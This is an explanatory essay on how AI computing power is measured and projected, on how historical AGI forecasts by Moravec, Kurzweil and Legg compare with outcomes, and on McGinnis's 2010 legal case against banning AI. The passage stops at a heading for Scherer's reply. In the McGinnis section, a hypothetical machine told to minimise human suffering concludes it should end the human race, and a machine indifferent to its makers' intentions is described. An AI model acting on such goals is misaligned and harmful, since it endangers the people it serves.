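# Exponential growth in computing power and forecasts of artificial general intelligence

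## How computing power is measured and projected

Computing has grown cheaper at a roughly exponential rate for decades, and since the 1960s people have extrapolated that trend to estimate when machines might match human intelligence. These forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence, or general AI, meaning an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work people can do. Some forecasters define it differently, so a date makes sense only alongside its author's definition. European law has a similar-sounding category, the "general-purpose AI model", but its requirements are much less demanding, and the models behind ordinary chatbots already meet them. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), quotes the EU's AI Act, under which the category covers models that show "significant generality" and can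 competently perform many distinct tasks.

### Units

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. People in the field call computing power "compute", and they use the word for both a rate and a total. The rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), describes a chip or a data centre, while the total, in FLOP, describes a finished job. The two relate as speed does to distance, and their abbreviations are easy to confuse. Some papers add to the confusion by giving totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, which is a little under 10^20 FLOP.

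Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing a model. Inference compute is the computation that goes into running the model afterwards. For a language model, both follow from its size. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

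training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to companies how to count compute, because some duties in the AI Act depend on it. In one worked example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 7.6 billion operations per token.

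The total also depends on what is included. For the largest models, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discarded. It leaves out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. Many developers publish no figure, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, grades its estimates by how far off they could be. In its methods guide, *Estimation*, the best grade means within a factor of 3 either way (with 90% confidence), the middle grade within a factor of 10, and the loosest within a factor of about 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the loosest grade because the estimate rests on second-hand reports.

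AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

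The usual measure of computing capacity compares chips by their specifications on paper. It works less well for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by the usual measure, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip links.

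### Two identities behind every projection

The first identity describes the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A manufacturer's peak figure assumes that every part of the chip is always busy, but in a real training run, chips wait for data from memory and from one another. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs and rarely above 75% even for a single chip working alone.

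Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is about the speed of an H100. They run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a realistic size for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

Two of the four factors soon run out. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a developer at 40% has at most a 2.5-fold gain left. Stretching the run from 100 days to a year gives a factor of 3.65, and few developers would want to wait much longer than that for a model. Exponential growth over many years has to come from more chips and faster chips. When Epoch AI divided past growth in training compute among chip numbers, chip speed and training time, the number of chips accounted for about 40% of the trend among the top ten models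 and 48% among the top five. (The analysis left utilisation out.)

The second identity describes the same total in money:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Price-performance can be measured as operations per dollar or as speed per dollar. Published series more often use speed per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. Operations per dollar equals speed per dollar multiplied by utilisation and by the chip's working life in seconds.

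Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that 3.9 years typically pass between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If an H100 works for about that long, say four years, at 40% utilisation, it performs about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1.9 × 10^18 per dollar. The 100-day run above then uses about $180 million worth of chip time, while buying the 100,000 chips costs $2.6 billion. Either figure could be called "the cost of the run", and they differ by a factor of about 15, so it matters which one a forecaster means. Neither includes servers, buildings, electricity or staff.

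### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has grown by g^t after t years. It has doubled when g^t = 2, which gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 2.5× a year this is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or nine months. For 3.3× a year it is 0.693 / 1.194 = 0.58 years, or seven months. Replacing the 2 with any other factor gives the time to grow by that factor. The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, except the one for total capacity, which is from a separate Epoch AI page. The last column follows from the formula.

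| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Computing power of each quarter's new AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
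| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |

The 2.5× figure measures growth in the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter, while the 3.3× figure measures growth in the total available so far. The 3.3× figure also covers a period that includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year.

The price-performance figure needs the most care because long-range projections depend on it. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI took 24 types of chip and divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. It then fitted an exponential to the twelve quarters and found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This trend depends heavily on a single change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a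 rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Longer records show slower growth than 1.49× a year. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a growth rate of about 1.32× a year. Its earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Over a decade, growth of 1.49× a year compounds to a factor of 54, while doubling every 2.5 years compounds to a factor of 16.

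Some of the past gain also came from a source that is nearly used up. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. (The 49% figure corrects for this by weighting each operation by its number of bits.)

Growth factors multiply just as the quantities do, so the second identity provides a check on the table. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, which multiply to 5.2×, close to the 5× that Epoch AI measured for training compute. The periods do not match exactly, but using the slower long-run rate of 1.32× for performance per dollar gives 4.6×, still within Epoch AI's range of 4× to 6×. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and about one quarter from better chips.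 If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Counting operations misses this algorithmic progress. Effective compute includes it by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year.

Suppose that methods improve so that each year the same result takes a third of the computation it took the year before. Matching a model trained in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP would then take 9 × 10^26 FLOP using 2024 methods, because two years of progress reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. The model's effective compute in 2024 terms is therefore 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If physical training compute also grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and doubles about every three months. The factor of 3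 is only for illustration, and estimates of the real rate vary.

The concept is convenient, but it assumes that a better method reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. Some methods help only in large models, so the estimated saving depends on the model size at which old and new methods are compared. The concept is also not useful for measuring an invention that achieves something the old methods could not have achieved with any amount of computation.

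Prices also show how much progress the hardware curve leaves out. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and historical prices for running language models on standard tests, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Chips improving at 1.49× a year would explain only about a fifth of that, again on a logarithmic scale. The rest has to come from better methods and from economic forces such as competition between sellers. These are prices for running models, so the result does not translate directly into savings on training. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

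### From a compute curve to a date

Getting from any of these curves to a date for general AI takes three separate steps:

1. how much compute will exist at each future date;
2. how much compute general AI needs;
3. whether compute is what is lacking.

The identities and growth rates above serve the first step. The second needs evidence from somewhere else. Some forecasters have used biological anchors, quantities from biology such as the computation a human brain performs. Others have used scaling laws, which are measured formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. With a requirement in hand, the arithmetic is short:

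years to wait = ln (compute needed / compute today) / ln g

Suppose the largest training runs today use 5 × 10^26 FLOP and general AI needs 5 × 10^29, a thousand times more. If training compute grows 5× a year, it will reach that level in 4.3 years. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than estimated, the date slips by only another 4.3 years. At 1.49× a year, the rate for chips alone, the same error delays the date by 17 years. Fast growth therefore makes a forecast less sensitive to errors in the estimated requirement, but very sensitive to whether the growth will last.

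The third step remains uncertain even if both numbers in the formula are right, because the result is only the date at which enough hardware exists. General AI arrives then only if developers also have the methods and data to use that hardware. Erben and colleagues call training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before its release, but they also find that capability has become less closely linked to compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Models now gain ability from extra computation while they answer, and from training data that other models generate. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with authors from Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely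 heavily on other techniques. Pre-training compute can therefore level off while models keep improving, and a forecaster who tracks only pre-training compute would miss that improvement.

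## 1965 to 2009: Moore's law and the comparison with the brain

Early forecasters used the falling price of computers to estimate future compute, and used the human brain to estimate how much compute general AI needs. Critics at the time mostly attacked the further assumption that hardware was what AI lacked.

### What Moore's law measures

In a 1965 article, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He projected that the trend would continue for ten more years, taking the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. The two-year rate is often misattributed to the 1965 article, and *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2024) makes this mistake. Over a decade, doubling every year produces 1,024-fold growth, while doubling every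 two years produces 32-fold growth.

Moore's law describes the number of components per chip. People also use the name for chip speed and computing per dollar, which are separate quantities. All three rose together for about thirty years because of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers halve all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, it switches twice as fast and uses a quarter of the power. Four of these transistors fit in the space of one old one, so the chip can do eight times as much switching without getting any hotter.

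In the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling, because at very low voltages transistors leak too much current even when they are off. Transistors kept shrinking, but chips could no longer run much faster without overheating. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, as *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) notes, and chipmakers used the extra transistors for more processors working side by side. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the AI researcher Shane Legg (2009) gives the rule of thumb that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its speed, so a hundred processors at a tenth of the speed do ten times the work for the same energy. Only programs that can divide up their work benefit. Neural networks can, so AI kept gaining from new chips while ordinary programs gained much less.

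### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the comparison with the brain for decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. Moravec's experience with robot vision convinced him that they were too slow. By comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits, he first estimated that matching the brain would take 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the late 1970s, argued that engineers could close this gap in ten years. He later said that this forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came.

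He used a better method in *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). It has four steps:

1. The retina does some image processing of its own. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
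3. The whole brain is much larger. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by number of neurons, a factor of about 10,000, and got 10^13 operations per second. In 1998 he scaled up by volume, a factor of 100,000, and got 10^14, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.
4. The price curve for computers then gives the date at which that much computing becomes affordable.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for efficient programs that do the same job as brain tissue. Simulating the tissue itself would take more. The estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. It also depends on the assumption that programmers can imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina's edge detectors.

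Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), doubted that such a specialised, flat piece of tissue could stand for the cortex. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 10^12 to 10^13 operations per second. That would make Moravec's figure too large, although Sandberg wrote that it was too small. He got 10^16 when he instead counted signals between groups of cortical neurons. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He also argued that the end result of a computation matters more than the amount of switching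 behind it.

These estimates span a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that shifts the date by 20 years. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study was far more thorough, but its range was about as wide.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a computer of about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check works only if that fraction is right, and nobody had measured it. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

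Moravec based his dates on price-performance, which he put at a thousandfold improvement every twenty years in *The Universal Robot* (1991). In 1988 he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The two dates are consistent, since a ten-thousandfold fall in price takes 27 years at that rate. He expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028.

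Ten years later Moravec's target was ten times higher, but computers were also improving faster. He plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 and found that the doubling time had fallen from two years in the postwar period to 18 months in the 1980s and about one year in the late 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would be complete in 2017 at one doubling a year, in 2027 at one every 18 months, and in 2037 at one every two years. Moravec predicted that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030, so he left room for a slowdown even though he thought the pace might increase. Supercomputers would reach that level sooner, but he doubted that anyone would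 use a $20 million machine to do one person's work.

*The Universal Robot* forecasts that a humanlike robot would take longer to develop than the hardware. It describes four generations of robots, each with more of the abilities of an animal or a person. The first, in 2000–2010, would do household chores by following fixed programs. The second would learn from experience, and the third would simulate actions before trying them. Robots with "most of the abilities of a human being" would follow in 2030–2040.

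### Kurzweil: growth before and after the chip

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, brought this kind of reasoning to a wide audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that computing power per dollar had grown exponentially since around 1900, through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one approached its limits, the next took over. He inferred that another technology would replace the integrated circuit, and that the growth rate itself would keep rising. This argument was broader than Moore's law, which the economist John Quiggin called the key to Kurzweil's case for AI when he reviewed the book on its release. Quiggin reprints that review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

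Moravec's data support the historical part, showing a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, before electronic computers. The inference to a sixth technology is weaker. Engineers have found replacements five times, but that record doesn't establish when the next one will arrive or how fast it will improve.

Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second. Estimates scaled up from individual brain regions, including Moravec's, had come to 10^14 or 10^15, and he chose a higher number to be safe. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, when a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He allowed the extra years for software, which he expected researchers to develop largely by scanning the brain and working out how its regions function.

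His other date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of 2005. It isn't a date for general AI, although people often quote the two dates together.

Some retellings also get the brain figure wrong. Orf (2026) reports in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* that in 1999 Kurzweil expected general AI in 2029, once technology could perform a trillion operations per second. The date is right, but the threshold is far too low, because according to Moravec the largest supercomputers had already reached a trillion by 1998.

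### Legg: a probability distribution

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds on LINPACK, a standard test in which computers solve systems of equations. He projected 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." Much of Legg's post concerns neuroscience, although Qureshi presents the forecast as an extrapolation of Moore's law. Legg wrote that the brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, a method that AI researchers already understood, and he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

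Legg's forecast for "roughly human level AGI" peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The mean was later than the peak because he gave some weight to the 2030s. People sometimes quote "2025 to 2028" as if it were his range. In the comments, researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other experts disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

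Forecasts like these had reached other fields by 2010, when the legal scholar John McGinnis used them in an argument about AI policy.

### Which hardware predictions held

The table compares each forecast with what happened. The 2025 figure of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 is based on the price and peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Reached in 2004 for about $6 million |
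| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | Reached early |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s | 4 × 10^13 in 2025, or about 8 × 10^13 after adjusting for inflation |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 in a supercomputer by the early 2010s | Reached in 2011 by Japan's K computer |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 by around 2020 | 4 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Legg, 2009: 10^18 on LINPACK by 2020 | 4 × 10^17 in 2020, and 10^18 in 2022 |
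| Legg, 2009: 10^20 on LINPACK before 2030 | About 2 × 10^18 in 2025 |

The 2004 machine, which Moravec cites, was a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech. Moravec's 1998 prediction that supercomputers would match the brain within a decade also held. In the late 2000s the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, rated a $30 million IBM Blue Gene at over 10^14 instructions per second. Legg reported in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards already reached about 10^13 FLOP/s.

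Moravec's $1,000 forecast of 1998 has roughly come true if one counts the peak speed of a specialised chip doing 16-bit arithmetic, though he had general-purpose computers in mind. Kurzweil's forecast is short by a factor of about 260. If price-performance kept improving by 1.32× to 1.49× a year, the range Epoch AI measured, closing that gap would take another 14 to 20 years. The doubling time has grown longer, whereas Kurzweil expected it to keep shrinking.

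A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and developers have built clusters of that size since 2024. Legg's 10^20 looks out of reach on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit numbers, but AI needs far less precision. AI hardware reached 10^20 early, partly because it uses lower-precision arithmetic and partly because companies spent much more on it.

### Why enough hardware did not supply the program

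Moravec's main evidence that hardware determines the pace of AI progress was that the computing power available to AI programs stalled between 1960 and 1990. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), because researchers went from sharing machines that cost millions of dollars to using their own $10,000 workstations. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

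The economist Robin Hanson replied that Moravec's examples came from fields that everyone knew to be short of computing power. Many AI researchers worked on problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, which faster chips would not necessarily help solve. Hanson also pointed out the odd implication that, if computing power is the bottleneck, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

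Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-equivalent machines in year 20. If funders kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on hardware, those ten would have the machines in year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. Moravec thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since a date predicted from a price curve then also depends on enough people running enough experiments by then.

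Wlodzislaw Duch, who works on computational intelligence, objected in the same commentary that the right structure is necessary as well as speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had promised machines that drew huge numbers of logical inferences per second, and little came of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. Its brain is a thousand times smaller than ours, but he estimated that AI researchers had been using computers a hundred million times too weak. This shortfall explains why AI had failed so far, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed once computers were powerful enough.

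In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec treats computing power and programming skill as partly interchangeable. With a wiring diagram of the brain and good models of neurons, researchers could simulate it directly, which takes enormous computing power but less insight. More abstract programs need less power, perhaps no more than existing computers have, but are much harder to find. His estimate of the computing power needed lies between these extremes. Legg argued that faster computers also help researchers search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

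Later events partly supported both Moravec and his critics. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on what had held them back. Datasets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow, but researchers had also set the networks' starting values badly and used the wrong kind of non-linearity, the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. I think this supports Moravec more than his critics, because those two errors of method were small compared with the shortage of computing power. However, his price curve did not measure the separate shortage of data.

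The forecasts also left out the computation needed for training. Training the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example takes as much computation as using it to process ten trillion tokens. *Moore's Law*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this training requirement as one possible reason why the hardware Moravec forecast did not bring human-level AI in 2010. (It treats 2010 as his date for AI itself, but he gave that date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.) The collection also describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection that the amount of computation the brain uses is no guide to how much an AI needs.

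By 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the result into every robot. Developers now do something very similar on a larger scale. A machine 1,000 times faster than 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, and training xAI's Grok 4 took over a hundred times as many.

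### The dates in late 2026

Moravec's forecast dates of 2028 and 2030–2040 have not yet arrived. The humanlike machine he forecast has to see and move as well as a person, which most current definitions of general AI don't require. His price forecasts were good, but his timetable for robots looks poor. The versatile household robots he expected in 2000–2010 did not arrive in that decade, and strong machine reasoning, which he expected last, came before them.

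ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that Kurzweil stands by his old forecast of human-level AI in 2029. Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, whose date was 30 years away in 1999 and is now three years away. It fits Moravec's early forecasts better, because in the 1970s he expected the hardware within ten years, then within about twenty, before settling on the 2020s.

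Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed, and his company, Google DeepMind, was still describing general AI as close in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. An online profile, *Shane Legg*, reports that in December 2025 he expected "minimal AGI" in one to five years, probably about two. That agrees with his old mean of 2028, though "minimal" may be a lower bar than the "roughly human level" of 2009. The 2009 post did not define that level or name a test for it, and Legg predicted that sceptics would deny general AI had arrived even after it had.

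## 2010: a legal argument built on exponential growth

In 2009 the *New York Times* ran articles on machines that might outsmart people and on computer-driven warfare. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, a short essay for Northwestern University's law review, argued against the regulation that such fears might prompt. He thought AI as capable as people was plausible enough to deserve legal attention, and that governments could not stop it. So he argued that the United States should fund research into safe AI and use AI to make better policy.

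McGinnis defined "strong AI", a concept close to general AI, as "machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving". He expected such machines to surpass people soon after they appeared, because the process that produced them could keep improving them.

### Three premises

The first premise is functionalism, the view that thinking is separate from the physical system that carries it out, so a computer could think just as a brain can. McGinnis defends it against the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written directions for arranging the characters. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not understanding. McGinnis gives the well-known reply that the person and the directions together do understand Chinese. His legal argument does not need this reply,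 because a machine that could do all intellectual work would matter to armies and economies whether or not it understood anything.

The second premise is that computers will have enough hardware. McGinnis cited Moravec's projection that computers would be a million times more powerful in thirty years, and Kurzweil's forecast that hardware would match a human brain between 2025 and 2030. Even if growth slowed, McGinnis found it hard to believe that hardware would not reach that level by mid-century.

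McGinnis put the doubling time in Moore's law at 18 months to two years. Only the faster end of that range gives a million:

| Growth rate | Growth over thirty years |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 2^20, or about 1,050,000 |
| Doubling every two years | 2^15, or about 33,000 |
| 1.37× a year | About 13,000 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2^12, or about 4,100 |

The rate of 1.37× a year lies between the two rates Epoch AI found for the price-performance of graphics chips. At that rate, the forecast is about 80 times too high. McGinnis treated computing power as growing in step with transistor counts, although clock speeds had stopped rising about six years before he wrote.

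He did not say whether he meant the computing power available at a given price or the power of the largest machines, and the two have grown at very different rates. Epoch AI has measured growth of 5× a year since 2020 in the compute used for the largest training runs, a rate that gives a millionfold increase in under nine years. This growth comes mainly from developers spending more.

The brain forecast has the same gap. A supercomputer reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain in 2011, well before McGinnis's window. At recent growth rates, a $1,000 computer would not reach it until about 2039 to 2045, roughly a decade or more after the window but still within McGinnis's mid-century fallback.

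McGinnis's third premise is that programmers can turn hardware into intelligence. He offered no growth rate for this. In reply to the charge that fifty years of AI research had achieved little, he pointed to computers that had beaten the best chess players since 1997 and to cars that had driven themselves through city traffic. He thought it natural for AI to master formal, predictable problems before messier ones. He also cited a report in *The Economist* that better algorithms had mattered as much as Moore's law for decades. These points make progress likely but don't establish when it will happen, and McGinnis claimed only that strong AI was "quite plausible".

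### Why McGinnis thought a ban would fail

McGinnis argued in stages against his main opponent, Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems. In 2000, Joy had called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up the technologies that could lead to strong AI.

McGinnis argued that if the United States alone stopped AI research, hostile states would have more reason to continue, because computing power had become central to military strength. A worldwide agreement would need verification, which he thought harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb requires a few known technologies and a large industrial plant, whereas AI has many possible routes, and he wrote that the research "can be done in a garage", by institutions no richer than colleges. For the same reason, a government would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, who could also expect to make money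 from their results.

Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath against dangerous work. McGinnis expected many to refuse, and he expected governments and companies to draw others away from it. Even willing scientists could not reliably keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

He also opposed a ban on military robots. He argued that an army that risks only machines has less reason to use lethal force, and that robots are less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons. He counted it as another benefit that robots would favour the United States, though readers in other countries may disagree. An American lead would also give rivals the same incentive that makes his treaty impossible.

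McGinnis proposed government support for "friendly AI", which would not use its autonomy to endanger people, instead of a ban. He argued that evolution has made animals put their own welfare first, but AI does not come from evolution and need not seek power. He allowed for exceptions, such as AI systems that developers bred by making them compete. He thought AI was more likely to endanger people through indifference to their welfare, and that programmers could fix this by making AI weigh human values.

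The government could not define friendly AI well enough to write requirements for it, or even to offer a prize. McGinnis therefore wanted panels of experts to award grants, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine, starting with a small budget. But this difficulty also weakens his claim that indifference is easy to cure, because programmers have no clear target if experts cannot say what a friendly AI would look like.

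*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) illustrates the problem with an example from a leading AI textbook. A machine with the goal of minimising human suffering might conclude that it should end the human race, since people will suffer as long as they exist. Scherer, a practising lawyer, adds that a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still be indifferent to it.

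Finally, McGinnis argued that faster innovation gives governments less time to spot dangers and benefits. He thought AI was the one technology that could help them assess all the others, by testing more hypotheses, running better simulations and giving early warning. He compared this with global warming, which almost nobody recognised as a risk when industrialisation began.

But analysis is only part of what makes governments slow. Scherer describes how a US federal agency has to prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a central office and invite public comment before it can issue a rule. By the time the rule takes effect, the product it regulates may have caused harm or become obsolete. AI could shorten the analysis, but legislators would have to change the other steps.

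### What depends on the date

Most of the case against a ban would hold even if the brain forecast were wrong by decades. Rival states want any AI that is useful in war, and inspectors would face the same problems in 2050 as in 2030. McGinnis also expected AI below human level to be useful, because it could help explain social trends and predict the effects of policies.

The growth forecast matters more to the case for urgency. Without rapid growth, governments would need AI less to keep up with other technologies, and a legislature could reasonably leave friendly AI for later. McGinnis also limited his claim about enforcement to "current levels of technology", so the growth he predicted could make that claim false.

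More recent legal writers reach opposite conclusions without relying on a date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. An essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, published by the research institute LawAI, argues for "radical optionality", or keeping policy flexible while the course of AI remains uncertain.

### Whether the computing power reaches individuals

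The garage claim is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If building AI requires more powerful hardware, those with the most hardware should build it first, and their machines are hard to hide. If people can build strong AI in a garage today, current hardware is already sufficient, and the date when hardware matches the brain is of little use in predicting when AI will arrive. McGinnis can hold both views only if hardware equal to a brain becomes cheap and is also sufficient for developing the program.

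Training makes that second condition hard to meet. An individual who bought $10,000 worth of H100 computing and ran it for a year at 40% utilisation would get about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training. If price-performance kept improving at the rates Epoch AI has measured, 1.32× to 1.49× a year, the same budget would buy a training run as large as Grok 4's in 29 to 42 years.

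If better methods also cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the illustrative rate used earlier for effective compute, the wait falls to about eight years. McGinnis's claim is then false for the most capable models but becomes true, after a delay, for any fixed level of capability. A law could slow the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, but keeping that capability from everyone else later could be much harder.

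### Scherer's reply

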